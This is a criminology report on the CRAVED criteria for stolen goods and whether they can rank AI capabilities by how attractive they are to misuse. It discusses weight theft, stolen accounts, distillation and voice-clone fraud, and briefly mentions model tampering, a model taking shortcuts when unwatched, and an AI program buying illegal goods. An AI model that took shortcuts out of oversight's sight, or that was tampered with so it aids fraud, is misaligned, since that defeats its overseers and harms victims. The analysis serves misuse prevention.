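# Can the CRAVED criteria for stealable goods rank AI capabilities by how attractive they are to misuse?

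## What the CRAVED criteria are and where they come from

CRAVED is a checklist from criminology that describes the goods thieves prefer. The letters stand for concealable, removable, available, valuable, enjoyable and disposable. The criminologist Ronald Clarke proposed it in *Hot Products* (1999), a paper for the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, whose research unit he had earlier run. Clarke gathered the available figures on burglary, shoplifting and car theft and found that thieves concentrate on a few kinds of item, which he called *hot products*.

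Anyone who brings out a new product could use such a list, including AI developers. A company about to release an AI model has to decide which of the model's abilities need protection from misuse. The model may write computer code, imitate a voice, translate letters and summarise contracts. Offenders will adopt some of those abilities quickly and ignore others, and the developer would like to know which while it can still withhold some. CRAVED bears only on *misuse attractiveness*, the likelihood that offenders will choose an ability. *Severity*, the harm if a misuse succeeds, is separate, because an ability that hardly any offender wants may still do great damage if one uses it.

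### Crime as a matter of opportunity

Clarke's list grew out of *situational crime prevention*, the practice of reducing specific crimes by making them harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable, without trying to change offenders' character. Clarke (1997), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, traces the idea to Home Office research on young offenders in the 1960s and 1970s. Whether a youth ran away from a probation hostel or training school, or reoffended while living there, seemed to depend more on how the institution was run than on his personality or background. The researchers reasoned that everyday crime might also depend on its setting. In Clarke's view, most criminologists had confused explaining criminals with explaining crime. A burglary requires a burglar, a house he can get into and something inside worth stealing.

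This leads to narrow, practical measures, such as baggage screening at airports or ink tags that ruin a stolen shirt. By 2003 Clarke and his colleague Derek Cornish had collected 25 techniques. Evidence-Based Policing's *Refresher* reproduces them in five groups: increasing effort, increasing risks, reducing rewards, reducing provocations and removing excuses.

Some of the most striking evidence that opportunity affects behaviour comes from suicide. In 1958, when household gas in England and Wales was poisonous, it was used in 2,637 of 5,298 suicides. Suppliers then changed to less toxic gas and later to natural gas, which contains no carbon monoxide. By 1975 gas suicides had fallen to 23 and all suicides to 3,693, according to a table in *Opportunity Makes the Thief* (Felson and Clarke, 1998). Subtraction suggests that other methods replaced about two in five of the gas deaths, which is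 far from complete replacement. This estimate is crude because it ignores everything else that affected suicide in those years.

Steering-column locks had a less encouraging result in London. They became standard on new cars in England in January 1971. The textbook chapter *Situational measures and mechanisms* reproduces figures showing that the number of new cars taken fell from 192 in 1969 to 47 in 1973, while the number of older cars taken rose from 725 to 871. The total hardly changed. This looks like *displacement*, in which offenders who are blocked from one target, place or method switch to another.

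Clarke later explained that removing an opportunity prevents some crime if opportunity helps to cause crime, but that offenders go elsewhere if opportunity only determines when and where a crime happens. Felson and Clarke argued firmly that opportunity is a cause, and cited evaluations that usually found little displacement and never found it to be complete. The London figures suggest, however, that displacement depends heavily on what other targets are within easy reach, since in 1973 the streets were still full of cars without the new locks.

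Situational prevention also needs an account of how offenders decide. Clarke and Cornish called theirs the *rational choice perspective*. It assumes that an offender wants something (money, excitement, status, a ride home) and thinks at least briefly about effort, risk and reward, usually in a hurry and with poor information. The theory does not require careful calculation. If a theft becomes a little harder, the people who were only just willing to attempt it will drop out. Smith's *Rational choice* records that critics have repeatedly attacked this notion of limited rationality since the mid-1980s.

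The more useful point for a ranking is that what thieves want depends on why they steal. Joyriders want a car with good acceleration. People who strip cars for parts may prefer an older model whose components sell well, while a thief stealing for resale may want a luxury car, though not one so exotic that the police notice it immediately. A car's attractiveness to thieves can therefore be rated only for a specific kind of theft.

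The other main source is *routine activity theory*, which Marcus Felson and Lawrence Cohen proposed in 1979. It holds that predatory crime happens when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. The guardian is seldom a police officer. Felson and Clarke's examples are a doorman, a neighbour and a co-worker, whose presence discourages crime. Crime can therefore rise without more offenders. American burglary rose in the 1960s and 1970s as more homes stood empty during the day and household electronics became lighter. Felson and Clarke report that the best predictor of a year's burglary rate is the weight of the smallest television set sold that year.

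### From VIVA to CRAVED

Cohen and Felson listed four properties of a suitable target under the acronym VIVA: value, inertia, visibility and accessibility. Value means value to the offender, so record shops lose more copies of a current hit than of a Beethoven recording at the same price. Inertia is chiefly weight. A target is visible if offenders can see it, as when someone flashes banknotes in public. It is accessible if they can get to it, as when a shop puts it near the door.

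All this took up one paragraph of the 1979 paper. Clarke had three complaints about VIVA as a guide to theft. It covered every target of predatory crime, including people, although a thief choosing goods considers different things from a mugger choosing a victim. It also left out motive, which Cohen and Felson had omitted deliberately to set themselves apart from criminologists who explained crime by large abstractions such as class. And it dealt with the moment of taking but neglected both the earlier stage, when a product gives somebody the idea of stealing it, and the later stage, when the thief has to hide it or find a buyer.

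His remedy drew on the idea of "choice-structuring properties", a term Cornish and Clarke (1987) coined in *Understanding crime displacement* for the opportunities, costs and benefits that attach to a particular kind of crime. The attributes of goods are properties of this sort. A burglar can see and weigh them, but how much they count depends on what the burglar wants. From VIVA, Clarke kept value, turned inertia into "removable" and merged visibility and accessibility into "available". The other three CRAVED attributes get little emphasis in VIVA.

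*Concealable* goods are easy to hide during the theft, or hard to recognise as stolen afterwards. A stolen Rolls-Royce parked outside the thief's home would attract attention. Bikeoff's *Bikes Are A 'Hot' Product* illustrates that a thief riding a stolen bicycle looks like any other cyclist. The owner may not even notice some thefts, such as the loss of one coin from a full purse.

*Removable* goods are easy to move, though what counts as easy depends on the circumstances. A shoplifter can slip a few packets of cigarettes into a coat, while a burglar in the same shop after hours can carry out cartons. In an example Clarke borrows from the criminologist Ken Pease, robbers in the American West kept holding up the wagons and trains that carried silver from the mines until the silver was shipped in 600-pound lumps.

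*Available* goods are plentiful, within the thief's reach and preferably in view. Clarke applies this criterion at several scales. Car theft began only after cars were introduced, and an attractive new product such as the mobile phone can set off a wave of thefts. As cars age, they tend to pass to owners in poorer neighbourhoods, where fewer people have off-street parking and more offenders live nearby. Inside a house, availability may depend on whether the jewellery is lying on the dressing table.

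*Valuable* goods are those the thief thinks are worth having, and price is only one guide to that. A joyrider cares about a car's performance, and a teenage shoplifter may want whatever brand impresses other teenagers.

*Enjoyable* goods are pleasant to own or consume. Burglars take televisions and video recorders more readily than microwave ovens of similar value, and Clarke tentatively suggests that this reflects the pleasure-loving lives of many thieves and the people who buy from them. *Enjoyable* is probably the most loosely defined of the six criteria.

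*Disposable* here means easy to sell. *Step 31* of the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's guide for police uses this attribute to explain why batteries and disposable razors are among the items most often stolen from American drug stores, although few people get much pleasure from either. Clarke thought that ease of sale might largely determine how much thieves steal, as distinct from what they steal.

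### Four things in one house

A hypothetical burglar in the late 1990s wants money and has found a house containing some cash, a television, a food processor and a wardrobe. The entries below are rough judgements based on Clarke's definitions.

| Item | Concealable | Removable | Available | Valuable | Enjoyable | Disposable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Yes | Yes | Once found | Yes | Through what it buys | Needs no buyer |
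| Television | Once out of the house | With some effort | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Food processor | Once out of the house | Yes | Yes | Somewhat | Hardly | Poorly |
| Wardrobe | No | No | Yes | Sometimes | Hardly | Poorly |

National figures show the same pattern. The British Crime Survey of 1998, for which nearly 15,000 adults described their experience of crime in the previous year, found that burglars took cash in 41 percent of incidents, video recorders in 35 percent and televisions in 16 percent. Video recorders offered much the same entertainment as televisions but weighed much less. Clarke notes that food processors are rarely taken, and furniture does not appear in the survey's list of stolen items.

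The food processor is the best example of what Clarke added to VIVA. It is light, visible on the kitchen worktop, and fairly expensive to replace, so by VIVA alone it looks like a reasonable thing to steal. According to Clarke, thieves leave it behind because neither they nor their customers much want one.

All of this sorts the goods with hindsight, and tests of the criteria have to do better than that. The survey recorded what burglars took but not what they left behind. Owners also hide or lock up their most desirable things, so a list of stolen goods reflects what thieves can get as well as what they want. Clarke gave no scale for the attributes and no rule for combining them, beyond remarking that each may be equally important in describing which products thieves take. Anyone who wants to use the checklist to rank things therefore has to add a scoring method.

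### Spotting the next hot product

Clarke wanted the criteria to predict which products thieves would target. Pease and another British criminologist, Paul Ekblom, had described what typically happens when a new product reaches the market. The maker gives little thought to crime and modifies the product only after offenders have reaped what Pease called a "crime harvest". A good model of what thieves choose might let governments and firms protect vulnerable products before that happens.

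Mobile phones in the United States went through the whole sequence in the 1990s. Offenders copied the identifying numbers of other people's phones and made calls at those people's expense. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing puts the phone companies' losses at nearly $450 million for the six months to June 1996. The companies then introduced technical protections, and by December 1999 this kind of fraud had almost disappeared. Fraud by opening accounts under false names did not rise sharply to replace it, possibly because organised criminals could not mass-produce it in the same way.

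A product's attractiveness to thieves also changes with age, so any ranking of hot products needs a date. Felson distinguished four stages (innovation, growth, mass market and saturation) and expected most theft in the middle two, when many people want the product and not everyone has it. In an interview that Clarke quotes, a thief complained that a stolen video recorder had once fetched seventy or eighty pounds but now brought fifteen or twenty, because a new one cost no more than a stolen one used to.

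Manufacturers cannot be relied on to act when warned that their products are likely to be stolen. American car makers bitterly resisted a 1984 law that required them to mark the parts of models at high risk of theft, although marking cost less than five dollars a car. Manufacturers pay for such measures, but most of the benefit goes to other people.

### Carrying the criteria over to AI

An AI developer about to release a model is at the start of the same sequence. A *capability* is a kind of task that an AI system can do well enough to be useful, such as cloning a voice. *Model weights* are a file of learned numbers, and anyone who has the file can run the model with suitable hardware and software. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download. The main alternative is *hosted access*, in which people use the model through its provider's servers. The provider can then log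 what they do, refuse a request or cut off a user, and so may act as a guardian in Cohen and Felson's sense. *Safeguards* are the training, filters and account checks meant to stop a model from helping with harm.

Unlike a television, an AI capability usually attracts offenders because they can use it to commit a further crime. Clarke called such things "crime facilitators" and gave cars, credit cards and weapons as examples. Ekblom (1997), in *Gearing Up Against Crime*, likewise treated the misappropriation of products and their misuse in other crimes as separate problems for designers. Clarke points out that the same product can present both problems, since cordless drills and mobile phones are stolen in some crimes and used as tools in others. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treat AI as a tool and begin by asking what it can add "to the criminal toolkit today". CRAVED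 concerns an earlier step, when offenders decide which tools are worth acquiring.

Nobody appears to have published a CRAVED ranking of AI capabilities. Clarke and the criminologist Graeme Newman extended the criteria to information. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019) compares physical crime prevention with digital equivalents, and pairs a number plate that breaks when a thief removes it with online identity theft. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) applies routine activity theory to AI, but treats the model as the offender. Its experiment tests whether a note about a human auditor makes a model take fewer shortcuts. This report's application of Clarke's six attributes to AI capabilities is therefore original, and its scores are judgements that nobody has tested against records of misuse.

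## How well the criteria predict what is stolen

Clarke derived CRAVED from lists of stolen goods, so the criteria were bound to fit those lists. To show that they can also predict theft, a researcher needs figures on the things thieves could have taken but didn't. Of the sources Clarke reviewed, only the vehicle theft indices had such figures, because governments and insurers count the cars in use as well as those stolen.

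### The same cars ranked three ways

The Highway Loss Data Institute, which American insurers support, compares theft claims for nearly 300 car models during their first three years on the road. Clarke reports that for 1993 to 1995, claim rates ranged from 33 to 665 on a scale where the average was 100, a twentyfold difference between models. Clarke thought differences in security explained little of this, so something else about the models mattered a great deal.

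In 1992, Clarke and Harris measured how much the thief's purpose matters, using 121 car models sold in the United States between 1983 and 1985. They combined the insurers' index with a government index and added figures on how many stolen cars of each model the owners got back. They used these data to rank the models for three kinds of theft: stripping (taking radios, seats, wheels and other parts), temporary use (largely joyriding) and permanent retention (cars never recovered).

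| Model | Rank for stripping | Rank for temporary use | Rank for permanent retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Cabriolet | 1 | 26 | 77 |
| Buick Riviera | 34 | 1 | 66 |
| Mercedes 380SEL/500SEL | 8 | 100 | 1 |
| Lincoln Mark VII | 113 | 27 | 7 |

Thieves stripped 141 of every 1,000 Cabriolets a year, compared with an average of 13 for all the models. The models with the highest stripping rates were mostly German cars with good radios. Joyriders preferred American performance cars, and none of their top dozen models was in the top dozen for stripping or for permanent retention. Those two lists had four models in common.

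The Cabriolet's ranks for three criminal purposes average about 35, but that average is no use for protecting the car. Anyone ranking AI capabilities would likewise have to specify the criminal purpose.

Clarke and Harris could have misclassified some thefts because they inferred the purpose of each theft from what became of the car. For example, they would have counted a joyrider's car that ended up at the bottom of a lake as permanently retained. Clarke's explanations of the preferences are plausible, but he gave them after seeing the ranks. Research on cars stolen near the Mexican border came closer to testing a prediction. Field and colleagues, following an argument from 1987, reasoned that gangs exporting cars to Mexico would choose models also made there, since other models would look like illegal imports and be hard for buyers to get serviced. In Texas and neighbouring states, owners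 were less likely to recover a stolen car if Mexicans commonly drove the same model. This finding supports "concealable" and "disposable" together, but the effects of the two criteria cannot be separated.

### Parrots, livestock and fish

Several later tests concern animals. Species are convenient for this purpose because a researcher can list all of them, including those that nobody poaches.

Pires and Clarke (2012), in *Are Parrots CRAVED?*, compared Mexico's 22 parrot species. They correlated the estimated number of birds of each species poached in a year with one attribute at a time. Poachers caught more of the species whose nests were easy to reach and whose range overlapped with human settlement. They also caught more of the species that had been legal to trap in more years, which Pires and Clarke used as a stand-in for abundance. They caught fewer of the expensive species and fewer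 of the rare ones. Pires and Clarke concluded that poachers were opportunists. In this analysis, "available" and "removable" predicted poaching, but "valuable" did not.

In *Illegal and Legal Parrot Trade Shows a Long-Term, Cross-Cultural Preference*, the conservation biologists Tella and Hiraldo (2014) returned to the same data, added more, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They set aside the poaching estimates, which were based on interviews and fell into nine round-number categories, and counted 13,375 parrots that Mexican wildlife agents had seized between 1995 and 2005. They combined body size, colouring and the ability to imitate speech into one score for attractiveness, and found that poachers took attractive species more often than availability alone would explain. Amazons and macaws, which talk best, cost about six times as much as other parrots, and trappers caught them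 disproportionately often given the number of years in which trapping them was legal. The pattern was similar for birds seized at the American border and for legal exports.

The disagreement is mostly about method. If the most desirable species are also hard to come by, poachers may catch few of them even if they want them badly, and a correlation between price and numbers caught will miss the preference. Tella and Hiraldo's model can detect it because it includes both desirability and availability. Availability still mattered. For parrots seized in Mexico, years of legal trapping were a stronger predictor than attractiveness. The full model explained about two-thirds of the variation between species in the Mexican seizures, but less than a quarter in seizures at the American border.

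Neither analysis measured availability well. Officials had not based trapping permits on counts of each species, and Tella and Hiraldo suspect that officials may have kept trapping legal for some species because the trade in them was worth money. If so, the measure of "available" partly reflects "valuable". Neither study measured "concealable".

A national survey in Malawi asked 11,280 households about thefts of seven kinds of livestock. Thieves took more of the animals that were more common and easier to sell, and more of those that scored well on CRAVED overall. The other attributes individually showed no significant relationship with theft, but with only seven kinds of animal, a real relationship could easily go undetected.

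The best-designed of the animal studies, Petrossian and Clarke's (2014) *Explaining and controlling illegal commercial fishing*, paired 58 illegally caught species with 58 similar control species. It used a proxy for each attribute. A species counted as more concealable if it passed through more "ports of convenience", where inspection is lax, and as more removable if boats caught it on longlines. Larger fish counted as more valuable, and fish that appeared in more recipes as more enjoyable. The illegally caught species scored higher on every attribute. *Factors affecting crab and lobster species subject to IUU fishing* (illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing) applies the same design to ten illegally fished species and sixteen controls. The illegally fished species were again more abundant and more valuable.

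Pairing accounts for the things not stolen, but it fixes the share of stolen things in the sample. Petrossian and Clarke chose to make illegally caught fish half of their sample, so their results can show how the two groups differ but not how likely fishers are to take any particular species.

### Following the price

Economists have tested a single attribute, value, with much better data. In *The changing returns to crime*, Draca, Koutmeridis and Machin (2019) used records of items stolen in London between 2002 and 2012. They followed 44 consumer goods, along with jewellery, fuel and metals, and found that thefts of a good rose when its price rose. According to *Goods targeted in thefts 'change with market values'* (2016), a University of Warwick press release about an earlier report by Draca, a 10 percent price rise went with 3.5 percent more crime. Over the decade, thieves moved towards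 phones, bicycles and jewellery and away from audio equipment, televisions and DVDs.

This design has an advantage over the animal studies because comparing a good with itself over time holds several of its other attributes roughly steady. A bicycle in 2012, for example, was about as easy to hide and ride away as one in 2002. But a product's price may rise because it has become fashionable, in which case more people also carry one and thieves have more to take. Copper reduces this problem because its price depends on a world market that London's thieves and householders hardly affect. When the economists used world copper prices to predict local scrap prices, the link between scrap prices and theft was even stronger.

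Of the six attributes, "available" and "valuable" have the best record, although value predicted theft poorly in Pires and Clarke's parrot study. "Disposable" predicted theft in Malawi and in the fish research, but in the parrot studies it was hard to separate from price. The evidence for "removable" and "enjoyable" is mixed and depends heavily on which proxy is used. Researchers have barely tested "concealable", probably because it is hard to measure.

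### Explaining any list after the fact

A sceptic could say that the attributes are loose enough to fit any list of stolen goods once the list is known. For example, Bowers and Johnson (2013), in *Understanding Theft of 'Hot Products'*, a guide for police, class bicycles as difficult to conceal, while Bikeoff treats them as easy to conceal once stolen. Both readings fit Clarke's definition, so anyone who already knows that thieves like bicycles can choose Bikeoff's.

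Other thefts are harder to explain with the criteria. Burglars mostly ignore kitchen appliances in occupied homes, yet thieves in Charlotte, North Carolina, took so many from houses under construction that the police asked builders not to install them until the owners moved in. In American supermarkets, thieves often took incense, bath salts, baby milk and drinking straws. None of these seems to fit the CRAVED criteria, but they turned out to have uses connected with illegal drugs. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's guide advises officers who are puzzled by a hot product to search news reports and databases for this kind of explanation. That is sensible advice for police, but it is a poor way to test a theory because a determined search will nearly always find some explanation.

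Once a researcher commits to a measure of each criterion, the criteria can no longer be stretched to fit whatever is stolen. In Malawi, for example, most of the attributes did not predict theft on their own. Another test is to remove what is thought to attract thieves and see whether crime falls. In a British burglary project in 1998, researchers found that 49 percent of burglaries involved cash from coin-operated electricity meters. Removing the meters was a large part of the response, and burglary fell by more than half relative to the rest of the police division. This is strong evidence that the cash attracted burglars, but weaker evidence for CRAVED, because the appeal of cash is obvious without the six criteria.

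### How much each attribute counts

Clarke gave no weights for the CRAVED attributes, and a ranking can depend on them. In an invented example, someone scores bicycles and disposable razors from 0 to 2 on each attribute for a thief who wants to sell them.

| Item | C | R | A | V | E | D | Sum | Sum with C and D doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
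| Disposable razors | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 12 |

With equal weights, the bicycle is a hotter product than the razors, but counting concealment and ease of sale double reverses the order. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would give both items zero, because each scores zero on at least one criterion. Multiplication suits attributes that a thief cannot do without, but nobody has established which attributes those are.

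Project MARC, a European Union project on the theft of electronic products, made one serious attempt to find weights. Armitage and Pease (2007), in *Predicting and Preventing The Theft Of Electronic Products*, trace the project to Clarke and Newman's proposal for two checklists, one for a product's vulnerability and the other for its security. The project asked insurers, police, manufacturers and consumer organisations in ten countries to rate 15 products and give their reasons. Armitage, Clarke and colleagues (2006), in *Definition of Final Crime Risk Assessment Mechanism*, then weighted each factor by how often respondents had mentioned it.

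Frequency of mention shows what professionals think of when they consider theft, which may not be what influences a thief. The scores were also close together. Eight of the products, including an iPod, a laptop and several phones, had vulnerability totals between 55 and 63. Armitage and colleagues, who titled one section "Is This an Exercise in Self-Delusion?", judged the vulnerability checklist fit for provisional use but rejected the security checklist because they thought it would encourage unimaginative security.

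Theft data are a better source of weights, and Tella and Hiraldo used them to weigh attractiveness against availability, but this method needs many items. Seven kinds of livestock are far too few, because an equation with six weights and a constant has seven adjustable numbers and can almost always fit seven theft figures exactly, even figures drawn at random. Where data are scarce, it is more honest to follow Bowers and Johnson in treating each additional attribute as making theft more likely, and then to check whether the order stays the same under reasonable changes in the weights. If the order changes, the items are too close to rank.

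### What thieves want and what they can get

Clarke concedes that protection distorts theft records, which "measure what thieves desire and what they are able to steal". Many American supermarkets, for example, sell cigarettes only from a separate counter. When a trade association asked large drug store chains for their most stolen items, cigarettes were not on the list, although another national survey had found them among the goods that shoplifters took most from drug stores. Clarke suspected that the large chains guarded them better. Store detectives also distort the figures, because they watch the shelves they believe to be at risk and catch people there, so their arrest records confirm their beliefs.

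The bias can badly distort a ranking. Extra security considerably reduced thefts of several high-risk cars, including the Ford Escort in Britain and the Chevrolet Corvette in the United States. Someone who saw only the later figures might conclude that thieves had lost interest in these cars and that the extra security was unnecessary. A well-safeguarded AI capability could likewise leave few traces of misuse and look harmless.

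Comparing thefts from places or times with different protection helps show whether thieves prefer certain goods or just take what is easiest to steal. Shoplifters in American supermarkets have to get past staff and customers, while burglars come at night when the shop is empty. Both take cigarettes, alcohol, medicines and beauty products, though burglars take far more of each and often empty the cash machine as well. Since burglars take the same kinds of goods when no staff are there, thieves probably do prefer them.

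### What a fair test would need

To test whether the criteria predict theft, a researcher would have to choose a criminal purpose, list the items within a thief's reach, including unappealing ones, and write down the scores and weights before seeing any theft figures. Petrossian and Clarke's study does not meet this condition because it began with fish already known to be caught illegally, as such comparisons must.

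The test also has to count the items that thieves leave alone, because this can reverse a ranking. Tipper lorries made up 30 percent of the heavy goods vehicles stolen in England and Wales in 1994, and livestock carriers only 5 percent. But thieves took 56 of every 1,000 registered livestock carriers and 16 of every 1,000 registered tippers. At a record shop in London's Oxford Street, the rock and pop section accounted for nearly a third of stolen cassettes, but it had about the same share of sales, so the thefts do not show a strong preference for rock and pop.

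The tester should record how well each item is protected, and compare the CRAVED ranking with a ranking by price alone. If price predicts theft equally well, the other five attributes add nothing. The forecast also needs an end date, because thieves' targets change. Burglars in one British county switched from video recorders to DVD players between 1997 and 2003.

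## What exactly is taken when an AI capability is misused

Forecasting theft requires a list of the items thieves could take. For a shop, that list is its stock. The list is harder to draw up for an AI company, because an offender can gain the use of a capability by obtaining any of several things.

Suppose a company sells a voice-cloning service, and a fraudster uses it to call a pensioner in her grandson's voice. The capability is voice cloning. The model is the system that does the cloning, and other companies may have models that can do it too. The weights are the file that makes this model work. The account is the login customers use to reach the model, and the output is a recording that sounds like the grandson. The fraudster needs only the recording for this one fraud, and the harm to the pensioner is the same whichever account produced it.

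Offenders want the capability, but they get hold of a file, a login or an output. The company can close an account in minutes, but it cannot recall a copied weights file or a recording that somebody has saved. Some outputs also last much longer than others. A recording of one grandson is useless against other families, whereas a computer program written by a model may keep working for years and pass among people who have never used the model.

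### Five ways of taking

*Taking* means any way in which an offender gains use of a capability, including perfectly legal ones.

| Way of taking | What the offender gets | Is anything stolen? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use by a paying customer | Outputs, while the account lasts | No |
| Lawful download of open weights | A lasting copy of the model | No |
| Theft of weights | A lasting copy of the model | Yes in ordinary speech, though the owner keeps the file |
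| Theft of someone's access | Outputs, until somebody notices | Yes, a service that another person pays for |
| Distillation (training one model on another's answers) | A new model with some of the same abilities | Disputed |

A fraudster who pays for the voice service with his own card is much like a robber who hires a car. The provider has been paid, and the wrong is in how the customer uses the service. The developer of an open-weight model has invited everyone to take a copy, so someone who uses it for harm may break the licence but has not stolen the model. Customers who sign up under false names are a borderline case, since they deceive the provider without taking anyone else's account.

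Stealing model weights looks the most like burglary, but a court might not call it theft. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), an English court held that a student who had obtained an exam paper in advance had not stolen the information in it, because confidential information was not property that could be stolen. Prosecutors would probably charge someone who copied model weights under laws on computer misuse or trade secrets instead. The legal label matters less for predicting what offenders will do than the fact that they have to break in.

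Theft of access has a close precedent in the cloned mobile phones of the 1990s, where the owner kept the phone and the criminal took only the service. Clarke mentions that drug dealers widely used cloned phones, so the stolen service was a tool for other crimes. Clarke and Newman's *Introduction* to a 2005 volume on product design lists phones, cable television boxes and parking meters among the products that makers have altered to prevent "theft of service". A stolen AI account fits that category. Its owner may have to pay for the thief's use, and may lose the account if the provider suspends it.

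Distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers, is the hardest case to classify. The person doing it may pay for every answer and never touch the existing model's file. AI companies commonly forbid customers to train competing models this way, but a competitor could reply that it has only learned from a product it bought, as a chef might learn by eating at a rival's restaurant. Whether this is theft depends on whether a company can own an ability as well as the file that produces it.

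Ekblom's distinction between misappropriating a product and misusing it is a better way to sort cases of misuse than asking whether anything was stolen, because so much taking is lawful. A firm that steals weights to run an honest translation business misappropriates the model without misusing it. A fraudster with a paid account misuses the model without misappropriating it, and a fraudster with a stolen account does both.

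*How to police the future* (Ekblom, 2005) describes a broader scheme, the "Misdeeds and Security" framework, which grew out of Home Office work on new technology. A group of scientists, engineers, forensic scientists and police used it to review innovations and pick out those that mattered for crime. Ekblom wanted designers to "think thief" about their own products, and an AI developer preparing a release has to do something very similar. But the framework is meant to identify the broad kinds of crime risk a product faces, not to rank products by their appeal to offenders.

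### Targets and tools

A critic could use Ekblom's distinction to argue that CRAVED is the wrong checklist for AI, because it describes targets of theft and a misused AI capability is a tool for some other crime. If both claims are true, ranking capabilities by CRAVED seems like judging a crowbar's usefulness to a burglar by its resale value.

Clarke presents CRAVED only as a model of theft targets. He and Newman distinguish targets, such as cash and jewellery, from tools, such as guns and spray-paint cans. They write in *Designing out Crime from Products and Systems* that ordinary products can supply "the means or the temptation" for crime, and CRAVED was built to describe the temptation.

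Offenders mostly want an AI capability for what it helps them do, rather than for itself. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 34* defines physical facilitators of crime as things that "augment offenders' capabilities" or help them to overcome prevention measures. A lorry, for example, allows thieves to move more goods. A model that drafts a fraudster's letters similarly extends what he can do. But some offenders want the output itself, such as somebody who makes fake sexual images of a neighbour for his own gratification, just as a shoplifter may want whisky to drink.

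*A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) summarises Hayward and Maas's 2021 classification, which separates crimes *with* AI, such as using it to deceive people online, from crimes *against* AI, such as corrupting a model's training data, and crimes *by* AI, in which the system acts with some autonomy. In one example of a crime *by* AI, a program bought illegal goods online. Ranking capabilities by how attractive they are to misuse concerns crimes *with* AI, because it assumes that a person chooses a tool for a purpose. A crime *against* AI can be a step towards a crime *with* AI, as when somebody tampers with a model so that it will help with fraud.

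The ranking mostly excludes crimes committed by AI. Campedelli thinks criminologists should study AI agents as actors that interact with one another, and questions whether theories of crime developed for humans will be enough. CRAVED would certainly need revision, since it is unclear what the criterion "enjoyable" could mean for a machine.

Even if both premises always held, the critic's conclusion would not follow, because it also assumes that the qualities of a good target are irrelevant to the choice of a tool. A car stolen for a raid is a counterexample. Robbers want a getaway car that they can find and take quickly and that will not attract notice on the road, so "available", "removable" and "concealable" all apply. "Valuable" applies too, because they value speed, much as joyriders do. "Enjoyable" and "disposable" hardly matter, because the robbers will abandon the car within hours.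 Four of the six criteria therefore still help to explain the choice. But the robbers also need a car that is certain to start, which none of the CRAVED criteria obviously covers.

Clarke warns that "the latest tools used by thieves become hot products for theft" and gives the cordless drill as the example. The drill is worth stealing partly because it is useful in burglary, so a tool's usefulness can count towards "valuable". But a burglar can also buy a drill from a hardware shop. In that case "removable" barely matters, because he can carry the drill out openly, and he has no need to resell it.

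Misuse by a paying customer, or by someone who has downloaded open weights, resembles the case of the bought drill, so the critic is partly right. CRAVED can help show which tools are easy to acquire and worth acquiring, but it gives little guidance on how well they work for an offender.

### A checklist for weapons

Clarke and Newman devised a separate list, MURDEROUS, for one kind of tool, the weapons that terrorists prefer. It belongs to the approach they set out in *Outsmarting the Terrorists* (2006), and they explained its nine attributes in a 2008 guide for police chiefs from the COPS Office, the part of the US Justice Department that supports community policing. The table's comparisons with CRAVED and applications to AI are new.

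| MURDEROUS attribute | Appeal to a terrorist | Nearest CRAVED attribute | Equivalent for an AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multipurpose | Suits several kinds of attack | None | Helps with several kinds of crime |
| Undetectable | Gets past security | Concealable | Providers and victims do not notice its use |
| Removable | One or two people can carry it | Removable | Offenders can run it on their own machines |
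| Destructive | Kills many people quickly | Valuable | Achieves what the offender wants |
| Enjoyable | Is exciting to use | Enjoyable | Is fun or satisfying to use |
| Reliable | Works when needed | None | Gives usable results nearly every time |
| Obtainable | Is easy to buy, steal or make | Available | Is easy to reach by any of the five ways of taking |
| Uncomplicated | Needs little training | None | Needs little technical skill |
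| Safe | Is unlikely to injure its user | None | Is unlikely to backfire on its user |

The overlap exists partly because Newman and Clarke drew on research on hot products, which they cite to support "removable". They point out that a portable weapon is also easy to steal. They think theft is probably the most common way for terrorists to get weapons, so terrorists choosing a weapon are often also choosing something to steal.

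"Disposable" is the one CRAVED attribute with no counterpart in the criteria for terrorists' weapons, because terrorists do not care what a weapon would sell for. This is a serious gap for AI, where someone may steal an account only to sell it. "Concealable" is also broader than "undetectable". Clarke's term covers whether anybody can recognise the thing as stolen afterwards, which matters to a thief whose use of an account has to pass for the owner's.

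MURDEROUS also covers how well a weapon performs. In January 1975 terrorists at Orly airport, near Paris, fired a grenade launcher at an Israeli airliner and hit a Yugoslav plane instead. Newman and Clarke use this failure to show why terrorists avoid complicated weapons. They call availability perhaps the most important attribute, but their discussion of portable anti-aircraft missiles suggests that it is far from sufficient. Manufacturers had produced an estimated 700,000 of these missiles since the 1970s, and the black market sold them quite cheaply, yet by 2008 terrorists seemed never to have used one against an American airliner. An AI capability that anyone can download may likewise attract few offenders if it is unreliable or takes an expert to operate.

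Newman and Clarke also apply the list to weapons of mass destruction, which meet few of its requirements because they are hard to make, unpredictable and dangerous to their users. This helps explain why terrorists have seldom used them, but it doesn't show how much harm such an attack would cause.

MURDEROUS has weaker evidence behind it than CRAVED. Newman and Clarke arrived at it "by trying to think like terrorists" and expected research to refine it. A decade later, Freilich, Gruenewald and Mandala (2018), in *Situational Crime Prevention and Terrorism*, found much support for applying situational prevention to terrorism in general, but reported problems with data and methods that made it hard to evaluate MURDEROUS fully.

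The list would need changes for other crimes because a fraudster, for example, has no use for destruction and would often prefer that the victim notice nothing. Using nine attributes instead of six would also make it easier to explain any pattern of misuse after the fact.

It is probably better to keep CRAVED and define its terms for tools. Reliability and range of uses can count towards "valuable", since Clarke already counts a joyrider's interest in performance there. The skill that a capability demands can count against "available". Safety is harder to place because it falls under two terms. The danger of getting caught belongs under "concealable", but the danger that a tool damages the offender's own computer belongs under "valuable", because it makes the tool worth less to him.

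### Thousands of abilities in one file

Shops can protect their hot products individually. When American drug store chains named their most stolen items, all eight that replied agreed on 46 of the 15,000 to 35,000 items a chain typically carries. Clarke wondered whether concentrating security on so few products might greatly reduce theft. A chain could at least try this by locking up the pain relievers and razors and leaving the shampoo on the shelf.

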